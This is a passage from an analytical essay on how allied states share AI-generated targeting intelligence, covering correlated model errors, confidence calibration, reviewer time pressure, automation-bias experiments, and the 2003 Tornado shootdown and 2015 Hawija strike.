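Systems can recover some of this loss if they know part of the overlap. *Split Covariance Intersection with Correlated Components for Distributed Estimation* (Cros, Amblard and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that uses what is known about the errors that estimates share. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends that, where possible, systems send each other what a new measurement changed instead of their full updated estimates. The receiver is then less likely to count old information again. Between allies, that would mean sending more detail about how each state produced its track, which they may be reluctant to do.

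Covariance intersection is meant for quantities such as position and speed, but the same weighting can be applied to labels. If two alerts each have a likelihood ratio of 9, the weighted result is still 9, and the chance that the vehicle is a launcher stays at 32%. This is a sensible default when B has no information about where the second alert came from, but if the alerts are independent, the officer sees 32% when the correct figure is 81%.

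### Why national models can fail together

Two allied states' models may make the same mistakes even if neither state sees the other's output. The models may have learned from the same public images, or both states may have adapted the same commercial base model. The models may also analyse the same commercial satellite picture, in which case a tarpaulin that hides a truck's load from one model also hides it from the other.

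Software engineers ran into this problem long before modern AI. They had hoped that separately written versions of a program would fail on different inputs, but an experiment by Knight and Leveson, cited in *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026), showed that such versions can fail on the same inputs.

The largest measurements of shared errors in AI come from language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If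 this holds for image models, two allies that each buy the best detector available could find that their detectors share more errors than they expect.

The problem may not be apparent from the suppliers' names. In the same study, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. They also found that a model used to grade others tends to overrate those less accurate than itself, because it marks shared mistakes as correct. B could make the same error if it judged A's model by how often it agreed with B's own.

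*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made on 568 questions. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters typically range from 0.1 to 0.3. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that choosing models from different families made little difference to how often pairs agreed on something false. By one method, the rate was 9.8% for models from the same family and 8.9% for models from different families; by another, it was 8.4% and 8.9% respectively.

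These are language models answering questions, and detectors that look for launchers in drone video may behave differently. In *Ten Architectures, One Error*, Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to the truck example. They trained ten very different kinds of model to classify land cover in aerial imagery of one agricultural scene. All ten misclassified the same 1,779 pixels in one training run, and they all misclassified 1,156 of those pixels in all five runs. Most of the shared errors came from confusing two classes, which the researchers attribute to how similar the two look in the wavelengths the sensor recorded.

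The ten models learned from the same data, so the test does not show what would happen between states that train their models on separate images. It does show a limit on what a second model can add. If a load of pipes and a set of launch tubes look the same in a particular camera's images, ten models will not tell them apart, but a radar or a person on the ground might.

A shared base model creates a similar risk. Developers often take a large model that already recognises general image features, leave it unchanged and train only a small final part for their own task. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) warns that several final parts trained this way may give highly correlated predictions, even if they start from different random settings. Two countries' launcher detectors could differ in name, owner and final training but depend on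 the same features.

An enemy decoy that fools one model might fool the whole coalition. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that common AI designs reduce the variety of thinking that commanders need to recognise deception and surprise. This is an argument about command, not a measurement, but the tests on models make it more plausible.

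Comparing A's and B's separate error rates cannot establish that their errors are independent. Two detectors that are each wrong 10% of the time may fail on different vehicles or on the same ones. Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, explains that measuring how the errors are linked requires paired errors, recorded by both systems for the same thing at the same time. Allies would therefore have to run their models on the same vehicles and compare the mistakes one by one.

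### What a score of 0.94 means

Two models can both give a vehicle a score of 0.94 even if their detections at that score are correct at different rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 94% of the detections it scores at 0.94 are correct. But a model may not be well calibrated, and training it to find more launchers does not necessarily improve its calibration.

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) measured how closely confidence scores matched accuracy in five detectors. They trained all five on the same pictures of roads on clear days, then tested them in clear weather, fog, rain, snow and at night. They grouped detections by score, compared each group's average score with the share that were correct, and averaged the gaps. In clear weather, the average gap was about 2 percentage points for three detectors from the widely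 used YOLO family, 20 points for Faster R-CNN and 44 points for DETR. Bad conditions widened the gap for the last two, to 28 points in rain for Faster R-CNN and 58 points at night for DETR. An ally that received only the scores could not tell which kind of detector had produced them.

The YOLO scores remained well calibrated in every condition, even when detection became much worse. For one detector, a standard measure of accuracy on trucks fell by 91% at night, while its calibration gap shrank slightly. The night images contained only 22 trucks, so the exact figure is uncertain. The two measures diverged because calibration covers only what a model detects. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that a missed object has no score. It adds that detectors produce many detections with scores near zero, which distort the usual measure of calibration.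 B could therefore find that A's scores are well calibrated without knowing how many launchers A fails to report.

Calibration can also fail when the images look the same but the mix of vehicles changes. Suppose half the vehicles in A's test images were launchers, while only one in 20 was in B's. Each model is perfectly calibrated on its own test images, and each gives a vehicle in the village a score of 0.94. If one vehicle in 20 there is a launcher, B's score still means a 94% chance that this vehicle is one. A's score corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 16, which with prior odds of 1 to 19 gives a chance of only about 45%. A's score is too high because it is calibrated for a setting where half the vehicles are launchers, even though the model recognises launchers as well as before.

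New terrain and weather usually change the images too. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection in unfamiliar conditions, reports that confidence scores may then become too high or too low, and that the error can vary by object type, size and region. Some of the satellite-image models compared in *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) tended to be overconfident where cloud covered the ground. *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), which uses a standard set of radar images for target recognition, reports that viewing angle, background and surrounding clutter can distort confidence. A model that is well calibrated for vehicles on open ground could therefore be badly calibrated for the same vehicles beside farm buildings.

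Some newer detectors search for whatever the user describes in words, so their scores can also vary with the wording. In *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026), a study of such models on images of plants, the same object might score 0.78 with one description and 0.15 with another. Two allies could run the same software on the same image and get different scores because one operator typed "rocket launcher" and the other typed "truck with tubes".

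Engineers can often correct confidence scores by checking them against known objects. The usual techniques need labelled examples from the conditions in which the model will operate, and allies may have few of those at the start of a war. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews research in which correction improved a detector's scores in simulated fog, but the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects.

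Developers may not have measured calibration at all. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found almost no work on calibration in research on large models for satellite and aerial imagery, which had concentrated on accuracy. If A's developers did the same, A might not be able to tell B what its 0.94 meant, even if it wanted to.

### When national models disagree

In May 2026 Major General Paul Lynch, a British Royal Marine and NATO's deputy assistant secretary general for intelligence, described a case in which two member states, each using its own AI model, send contradictory intelligence reports to the same NATO commander. According to Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel*, each state has trained its model on its own images, with its own labelling conventions and priorities. Lynch asked which report the commander should use, "on what basis, with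 what confidence", and said no single nation could solve the problem alone.

The scenario was hypothetical, but the earlier numbers show why it is hard. If A's detector flags a vehicle and B's equally good detector examines it independently and finds nothing, B's negative result has a likelihood ratio of one ninth, which exactly cancels A's alert. The chance that the vehicle is a launcher returns to 5%, the same as before either detector examined it.

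Now suppose B's detector finds only half of all launchers but wrongly flags just 1% of other vehicles. Because it often misses real launchers, its failure to flag a vehicle is much weaker evidence, and the probability is about 19%. The commander would need both detectors' error rates to know which figure applied. A higher confidence score in one report would not settle the matter unless the two systems' scores meant the same thing.

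The reports may not disagree about the facts. A might label any vehicle built to fire rockets a launcher, while B uses the word only when rockets are loaded. If the vehicle is empty, both reports could be right. A commander who chose the more confident one would be assuming it had better evidence, when the two only define "launcher" differently.

Lynch called for common documentation of AI models, among other standards. Military Times reported that he wanted one common AI model for partners across NATO, but his remarks quoted in Breaking Defense refer to common documentation and interfaces. The difference matters because a single model would remove many of the contradictions by making every ally repeat the model's errors.

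Disagreement between allied systems can help expose false alarms. In the population of 4,000 vehicles, A's system wrongly flags 380 as launchers. A fully independent detector in B would fail to confirm 342 of these, but it would also fail to confirm 18 of the 180 launchers that A had found. The officer should therefore treat disagreement as a reason to investigate, not as proof that A is wrong. If B's system copied A's half the time, it would expose only 171 of the false alarms.

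This is a good argument for using several systems, provided they really differ. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that when every model in a group is wrong, disagreement among their answers at least reveals the failure, which identical answers would hide. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) measures how much the errors of several detectors overlap. The less they overlap, the more likely a suitable way of combining the detectors is to avoid a wrong result.

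Even then, the gain may be modest. *FailBench* (2026) tested models that judge whether a robot has completed its task and found that they mostly made mistakes on different examples, yet combining the three best raised the score only from 0.76 to 0.78. When models disagree, there still has to be a way to determine which one is right, and in a vote two mistaken models can overrule a correct one.

The sovereign systems that European governments want could give coalitions more of this independence, but only if their developers don't rely on the same base models and images. B's officer may learn little from a second national model's analysis of A's drone video. B could learn more from a radar image of the truck or a view from another angle, even if it used a less accurate model to analyse it.

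## How connected systems reduce the scope for human judgement

A second look at a target is useful only if someone has time to ask for it. In July 2026 The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, published a scenario in which a coalition partner's model recommends a strike with a confidence score of 0.94, and an Australian officer has ninety seconds to authorise it. The legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. The target is one of seven on a list that the coalition's operations centre has been working on since the previous shift. The partner's intelligence staff, whom the officer has never met, have spent 16 hours building up a pattern of life, a record of the routines and movements around the target.

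No procedure exists for this situation, so the officer makes one up. Over the radio, the officer asks the Australian legal officer whether they are working to the partner's standard or their own, then asks the partner's intelligence staff one question and authorises the strike. The strike goes as intended, but the officer thinks about it for the next six months. According to the article, the officer was lucky to have invented the right procedure.

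### What fits into ninety seconds

Suppose the officer needs 15 seconds to read the recommendation and look at the image, and 5 seconds to give the order. Another 30 seconds of legal advice leaves 40 seconds, roughly enough for one short question and its answer.

The officer can check that the coordinates match the object in the image and, if the officer knows the limits by heart, that the strike falls within the officer's engagement authority and Australia's national caveats. If there is live video, the officer can also look for people nearby. The officer can settle one more point by asking the partner, and a good choice would be whether anyone has identified the target from a different sensor, because several alerts can come from the same few seconds of video.

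The officer cannot review 16 hours of pattern-of-life data in ninety seconds. The officer also cannot check whether 0.94 means a 94% chance, because that would take test results from similar terrain. The legal officer can say in thirty seconds whether the strike would be lawful on the facts the partner has presented, but cannot examine those facts.

### Less time for each decision

An officer with ninety seconds can still refuse, as the article reminds readers at the end. But if the partner's answer is unclear, the officer has no time to ask another question or check another sensor. The officer then has to either accept 16 hours of other people's work or reject it because of a vague unease. Bode points out in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025) that stress also makes automation bias more likely.

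The scenario does not include the reason the window closes after ninety seconds, which an officer would need to know. If the target is about to fire on allied troops, waiting could lead to deaths. If the aircraft is running low on fuel, another may be available in an hour.

An Australian analyst could have recovered much of the lost time, without extending the deadline, by working alongside the partner's staff during the 16 hours they spent on the target. The officer could then have used the ninety seconds to ask a trusted colleague what had changed. When a target appears without warning, there is no time for this preparation, so the officer needs the power to hold the strike until someone has answered that question, and commanders have to accept that some real targets will escape.

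### More recommendations for each person

The time available for each check also depends on how many recommendations arrive:

seconds per recommendation = reviewers × 3,600 ÷ recommendations per hour

The table assumes that four reviewers work without a break and divide the recommendations among themselves, so that one reviewer checks each. It also assumes that every recommendation has a well-calibrated score of 0.94, so about 6% are wrong.

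| Recommendations per hour | Time for each | Wrong recommendations per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30 minutes | 0.5 |
| 24 | 10 minutes | 1.4 |
| 60 | 4 minutes | 3.6 |
| 160 | 90 seconds | 9.6 |
| 480 | 30 seconds | 28.8 |

At 160 recommendations an hour, reviewers have ninety seconds for each decision, even if no target is time-sensitive. They also have to find nearly ten errors an hour, compared with one every two hours at the slowest rate. If two people must check each recommendation, each has half as much time.

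Average workload understates the delay in checking recommendations, because they do not arrive at regular intervals. Suppose an officer needs ten minutes per check on average, recommendations arrive at random, and some checks take longer than others. A standard queueing formula then gives an average wait before a check begins of 10 minutes at three recommendations an hour, but 50 minutes at five. At the higher rate the officer still has spare time overall, but a truck that will leave in ten minutes may be gone before the officer gets to it.

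The US Air Force has been testing how fast software can produce such recommendations in trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the second trial, in summer 2025, the tools chose weapons for targets that staff had already identified. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. One person reading all the solutions from a single tool in that hour would have had less than 0.6 seconds for each.

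The department says the software was as accurate as people. But Major General Robert Claude said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that some of the AI's plans were not completely viable. The errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather, and a reviewer needs expertise and time to catch them. One battle manager in the trial told DefenseScoop that the job was hard because "we get so many taskings at once", and found that the software helped.

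A reviewer with too many recommendations also loses the chance to ask whether a lawful target is worth attacking. The law of armed conflict permits attacks on military targets but does not require them. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, argues that limited capacity has helped restrain armed forces. He imagines people identifying 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system generating 50 in a day. Destruction could then increase greatly even if every strike were lawful. Shereshevsky presents this as theory, and says it is an open question whether armies in bitter urban wars would hold back without such systems.

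The simplest remedy is to limit how many recommendations each person reviews. Four reviewers who need ten minutes per check can handle 24 recommendations an hour, and any others have to wait or lapse. In a coalition, the state that approves the strikes would have to set the limit, because a partner that generates targets cannot directly see how tired the reviewers are.

### Options that never reach the screen

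People will not read 300 solutions to one problem, so software ranks them and people look at the top few. The Australian officer sees one target from a list of seven, and may not know how many other candidates the partner's staff and software discarded, or why.

War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes this kind of filtering from automation bias. An officer with automation bias sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. When filtering removes the alternatives, even a sceptical officer has nothing to compare the recommendation with. War on the Rocks attributes the problem more to institutions than to software, because institutions decide whether to reward speed or deliberation. Training officers to be more sceptical would therefore leave much of the problem in place.

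Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, describe how an ordinary request can narrow a decision. After an analyst chooses a target, new intelligence shows that it is about to move, so the analyst asks for strike options that use only forces already nearby. The system proposes a weapon with a larger blast and updates the estimate of civilian harm. The commander can weigh that harm against the risk that the target escapes. But because the analyst asked for strikes, the system might leave out the option of following the target until it reaches open ground. A commander from another state might not know how the analyst worded the request.

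Filtering can also favour the wrong targets. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that developers may unintentionally train a system to prefer targets that are easy to confirm over more important ones. Reviewers might find no fault with any target on the system's list, because the problem would be the more important targets it left out.

Software can also give commanders more options. In the second DASH trial, AI tools generated ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. A commander with ten workable plans may well find a safer one. But all ten were for striking targets that somebody had already chosen, so comparing them could not show that a target was wrong.

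The system could restore the missing choices by displaying the next most likely explanation for the object and always offering the option to keep watching. Staff from the receiving state could also inspect a sample of discarded candidates during quieter hours. Somebody could look at the imagery before seeing the label, to form an opinion the model has not influenced.

### Checks that each ally leaves to the other

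The Australian scenario involves two legal officers on two radios, the partner's intelligence staff and the Australian officer who approves the strike. Even with this many people involved, a mistake could go unnoticed because each may rely on another to catch it. The partner's analysts may assume that the Australian officer will confirm the target, since that officer has the authority to strike it. The officer may assume that the analysts have already confirmed it, since they have studied it for 16 hours. The Australian legal officer may concentrate on Australian rules and leave the facts to the partner's lawyer. Each of them is behaving reasonably, but the result could be that nobody has checked whether the evening's pattern of life still holds at 02:47.

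A second check can make a strike less safe if it makes people less careful with the first, as an example with invented percentages shows. Suppose each state's staff would catch 80% of errors if they believed they were the only safeguard. Two independent checks of that quality would miss 4% of errors. If both staffs relax because they count on each other, and each catches only half, together they would miss 25%, which is more than the 20% that one careful check would miss.

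When allied systems are connected, an officer can no longer tell which checks took place, because many of them are done in another state's headquarters. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want US policy to name one person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets. That would help within one army, but an American commander cannot simply order an Australian analyst to repeat a check. Allies would have to agree beforehand who performs each check and send the result with the recommendation. Both states should separately check the most important facts, such as the target's identity and whether civilians are present, preferably using different evidence.

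### Do people trust AI advice too much?

Experiments have produced conflicting results. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) describes an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then usually received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

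Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. People seem to become more trusting with a little knowledge of AI and more careful with a lot. They also changed their answers more often in harder rounds, but those rounds both gave them less time and hid more of the aircraft, so the result does not isolate the effect of haste.

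*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, who had done the same task. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. When the researchers counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

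Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time. That figure probably overstates their distrust, because it seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The number of rounds in the analysis roughly matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice.

Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-placed trust. But in the experiment, the description had nothing to do with whether the advice was right, and the cadets could not check it. An officer in a coalition who hears that an ally has thoroughly tested its model is in much the same position.

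Serving personnel may be more suspicious of AI than the aircraft studies suggest. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Shereshevsky and two colleagues built a replica of an AI targeting system. They ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system, especially if many civilians might be harmed. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave them more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias but stresses that this is one study with clear limits. More detail helps officers only if it lets them tell right recommendations from wrong ones, and higher approval alone does not show that it does.

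*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found signs of excessive trust among participants who had to tell enemy fighters from civilians in uncertain images. They reversed their identifications when a robot randomly disagreed. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) found that AI labels made no significant difference in shoot-or-don't-shoot experiments in Australia. Those scenes were simple, and participants felt able to trust their own eyes. The difference in the images may explain part of the disagreement between the studies. If so, an officer with only one still image from a partner's drone is more like Holbrook's participants than the Australian ones.

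None of these studies reports testing advice from a foreign system. In the aircraft experiments, the researchers presented the adviser as a member of the participant's own team. Participants also identified the aircraft themselves before they received advice, whereas the Australian officer starts with the partner's answer. Seeing that answer first could make automation bias stronger in a real coalition than in the experiments, but distrust of a foreign model could make it weaker.

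American, Canadian and British operators took part in the third DASH trial in September 2025, working with AI tools that planned responses to simulated military problems. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the official results. The tools took less than a minute, and the best produced viable plans 97% of the time, while people took about 19 minutes and produced viable plans 48% of the time. Henley does not report any test of how operators responded to a partner state's model.

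The comparison also favoured the best tool. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the problems fell outside the operators' normal training and that the organisers deliberately put them under stress. The winning company had carefully prepared the briefing data for its software. Even so, people forgot or misremembered details that the best software retained, as could easily happen in a war. The trial is decent evidence that AI can help staff to plan under pressure, but it did not test whether they could spot a misidentified target.

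### The case for speed

In *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, Hart (2025) thinks the greater danger is being too slow. Hart is a retired British air vice-marshal who advises Oracle, a company that sells the kind of cloud computing his plan needs. He writes that NATO struggled to handle 20 to 30 targets a day against a fairly weak state in Libya in 2011. A war with an equal opponent would require hundreds a day, and Hart wants software to raise NATO's capacity more than tenfold without more staff.

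Hart makes a serious military case for NATO to delegate authority in advance and to vary the degree of automation with the target and the situation. Strategic targets could stay under central human control, while some tactical strikes might involve no direct human decision. Enemy artillery may fire and move before a headquarters has finished discussing it, and every delay leaves allied troops exposed. An enemy will also attack headquarters and communications. Hart imagines a Swedish warship, a Norwegian fighter and Finnish ground troops in the Baltic that are cut off from their commanders and have to share data and choose targets among themselves.

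Hart is most persuasive about units that have lost contact. They cannot get approval however fast the process is, so they need authority beforehand. This could even improve some decisions, because commanders and lawyers would have days to agree on conditions. But they could not decide in advance whether a particular truck carries launch tubes or pipes. NATO could give the warship's captain authority to strike without fully automating the decision, by still requiring the captain to look at the target.

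Many supporters of AI tools say speed and judgement go together, because software takes over the tedious work. In its report on the first DASH trial, Breaking Defense described the goal as "freeing up the humans to strategize". Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect decision-support systems to make military planning faster and less labour-intensive while preserving human judgement. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, an Air Force researcher says a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's mental capacity, though the article gives no figures.

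A trial in May 2026 suggests that teams may use the time AI saves to do more taskings. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said one tasking had previously taken the team 50 minutes to an hour, but with AI they completed five or six in about the same time, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. That leaves only about ten minutes for each tasking.

Suppose a target takes 60 minutes of staff time, with 50 to collect and format information and 10 to judge it. Software cuts the 50 minutes to 2. If the number of targets stays the same, staff now have 58 minutes to judge each one. With five times as many targets, they still have the original 10 minutes for each. With ten times as many, as Hart proposes, they have 6 minutes per target, including only 4 for judgement. Although the software saves a great deal of work, staff then have less time to judge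 each target because commanders have used more than the time saved to strike additional ones.

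## What past strikes and friendly-fire incidents show

The best-documented mistakes in allied targeting happened without AI. Where reporters have linked AI to a deadly strike, the evidence so far is mostly about one state's forces using their own software.

| Case | Reliance on an ally | AI |
|---|---|---|
| A US missile battery shoots down a British Tornado, 2003 | The British crew relied on US troops to recognise their jet | None: the system followed fixed rules |
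| Dutch jets bomb a factory in Hawija, Iraq, 2015 | The Dutch relied on US intelligence | None known |
| US forces hit a vehicle in Barisha, Syria, 2019 | None known | Software reportedly spotted the vehicle |
| US strikes in Somalia since December 2017 | None known | In use, but the US keeps secret which strikes it aided |
| A strike hits a school in Minab, Iran, 2026 | None known | In use in the campaign, with a disputed role in this strike |

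The first two cases are still useful because in both, people had to act quickly or from far away on a conclusion that someone else or a machine had reached.

### A British jet and an American missile battery

Early on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot air-defence battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait. Both airmen died. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British Board of Inquiry's findings.

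The Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals and so threatens the battery. The computer applied fixed criteria to a track's flight path and other characteristics, including whether it failed to answer an electronic identification signal. These criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

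Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment should have saved the aircraft. It sends out a coded signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically. All coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and there was also an encrypted code, Mode 4. The battery sent a Mode 4 signal and got no reply. It could not use Mode 1 because it had not loaded the codes.

The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and some power failures gave no warning in the cockpit. Mode 4 had worked when ground crew checked it before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches during the flight. Yet the Board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any interrogation on the mission. The airmen thought allied radars could identify them, but the Patriot system treated the lack of a reply as one sign of an enemy missile.

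The battery's crew still made the decision to fire. They had about a minute to choose, and The Cove puts the whole sequence, from classification to the destruction of the jet, at three minutes. The rules of engagement allowed them to shoot in self-defence. Their training had taught them to react quickly and "to trust the Patriot system", and had not focused on identifying false alarms. The Board concluded that if the crew had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But delaying would have put the crew's lives at risk if the missile had been real.

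The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery, and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The Board believed that seeing it would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly, so better links between allied systems might have saved two lives.

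Links alone are not enough, though. In April 2003 US forces shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). No ally was involved, but the incident shows that agreement between several sites is weak evidence if they all make the same mistake.

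Links can also fail after people have come to depend on them. In another purely American case, the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet over the Red Sea in December 2024. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that for weeks beforehand the Link 16 network had regular outages and the IFF system repeatedly malfunctioned.

British and American investigators shared their evidence on the Tornado but stressed different causes. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, blamed the failed transponder for the misidentification and found that the Patriot crew had followed procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British Board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot and how its crew used it. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause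 was to blame. An ally that had read only the American findings might have repaired its transponders without changing the broad classification criteria.

The Tornado case involved automation rather than AI. The Patriot's criteria for recognising missiles had been programmed by people, so investigators could examine them and say what was wrong. A model that has learned to recognise missiles from data may have no comparable list of rules to correct. But the crew would still see a symbol and have a minute to decide whether to believe it.

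### The bomb factory in Hawija

Two minutes after midnight on 3 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in the Iraqi town of Hawija, setting off the explosives inside. *CIVCAS at Al Hawijah ISIL VBIED Factory* (2015), a US military summary, lists 136 buildings destroyed and 127 severely damaged. Media reports at the time put the death toll, including both civilians and fighters, between 70 and 150.

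The Dutch government later asked an independent commission to investigate why the strike had killed civilians, and the Ministry of Defence received the commission's report in January 2025 (Netherlands Ministry of Defence, 2025). The report (Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija, 2025) is the fullest public account of an officer in much the same position as B's officer in the truck example. The strike took place two years before Project Maven began, and the errors behind it came from people and a conventional computer program.

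Americans supplied nearly everything the Dutch knew about the target. The coalition had located the site in December 2014, and a US team in Virginia studied it. US intelligence agencies then had to say whether they considered it a valid target. Lieutenant General James Terry, the American commander of the coalition task force, approved the target on 29 May 2015. The Dutch became involved late, and largely because only they and the Americans had the small precision bombs the plan required.

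A computer program produced the collateral damage estimate. The first plan used five 500-pound-class bombs, and its predicted risk to civilians exceeded the coalition's limit of zero. Planners switched to one bomb of that size and five 250-pound bombs. The new estimate was that a daytime strike would kill one civilian, a guard, and a night strike would kill none.

But the program did not account for secondary explosions, which happen when a bomb sets off whatever is stored at the target. US doctrine stated this openly and left such damage, which it said "cannot be consistently measured or predicted", to the commander's experience and judgement. So the estimate of zero left out the greatest danger of bombing a building full of explosives. The Intercept (2022) reports that the estimate raised no concern beyond a single shed.

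### What the Dutch could and could not check

The Dutch officers who held the red card could check the plan against the law and their own rules, and they got it changed. It first set the attack for nine in the evening. One officer objected that people would be outdoors then to cool off, and another recalled that worshippers might be walking home from a mosque. They refused to take part unless the strike moved to around midnight. The American planner resisted at first because he would have to reschedule other things, such as a tanker aircraft, but then agreed.

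They could do this because it took only ordinary knowledge of how people live in a hot country. They were much less able to question the intelligence. Most of it came from the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that does not normally open its material to others. The senior Dutch representative at US Central Command told the commission that he had agreed not to criticise or question any intelligence he was shown. "Intel was intel and we trusted each other," he said in Dutch.

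He also recalled a rule that at least three separate sources had to support each target. As the calculations for copied alerts suggest, three sources are much stronger evidence if they are independent, but he could not find out whether they were. At the air operations centre in Qatar, Americans sometimes let the Dutch read classified material over their shoulders. One of the red card holders said he could sometimes tell from the Americans' faces what they thought of a plan.

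The Dutch did not see a comment from the CIA. The agency agreed that the factory was a target but "noted the potential for collateral damage" because of the residential neighbourhood next to it, according to the US Army's *Informal AR 15-6 Investigation Findings and Recommendations*. One red card holder believed there were no homes within a few hundred metres. The Dutch defence ministry received a copy of the US investigation in January 2016 with the comment blacked out. It first read the passage in a version released under the US freedom of information law.

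The commission found no sign that anybody had deliberately kept the comment from the Dutch, or that American planners had doubts about the strike. It therefore disagrees with campaigners who have called the comment a warning that the Americans withheld. The comment may even have influenced the choice of smaller bombs, although the commission could not confirm this.

Full access might not have prevented the disaster either. The coalition had detected home-made explosives at the site about six times, in observations of a few minutes each, but the target documents did not include quantities. Representatives of US Central Command told the commission that nothing had pointed to such a large blast, and that attacks on many similar factories had never caused one. The Dutch would have needed to know how much explosive was in the building, and it seems the Americans did not know. Still, an officer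 who knew that there were homes next door and that the estimate left out secondary explosions would have had good reason to ask about the quantity, and to refuse if nobody could answer.

The Netherlands had also made itself more dependent than it needed to be. It left two posts in Qatar empty because the people filling them would not have seen all the information. Denmark, which is not in the Five Eyes either, had an intelligence officer and a legal adviser at the centre. The Dutch military intelligence service did not place anyone in the coalition's target development cell until mid-2016, a year after the strike. According to PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, the commission concluded that the Netherlands had to rely entirely on its American ally.

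Some of the missing information was not secret. People lived as well as worked in Hawija's industrial zone, and displaced families probably sheltered there. The commission thought a well-prepared Dutch detachment should have known how Iraqi towns like Hawija are laid out.

### Checks that nobody made

After the strike became public, Dutch ministers told parliament about several safeguards that had not worked as they described. One minister wrote that experts had made an additional assessment of possible secondary explosions, but the commission found no trace of it. The two red card holders thought the minister might have meant them, but said they had made no such assessment. US Central Command said such experts were not normally part of the process. Ministers also said that the Dutch had consulted their legal adviser before accepting the strike, which was untrue.

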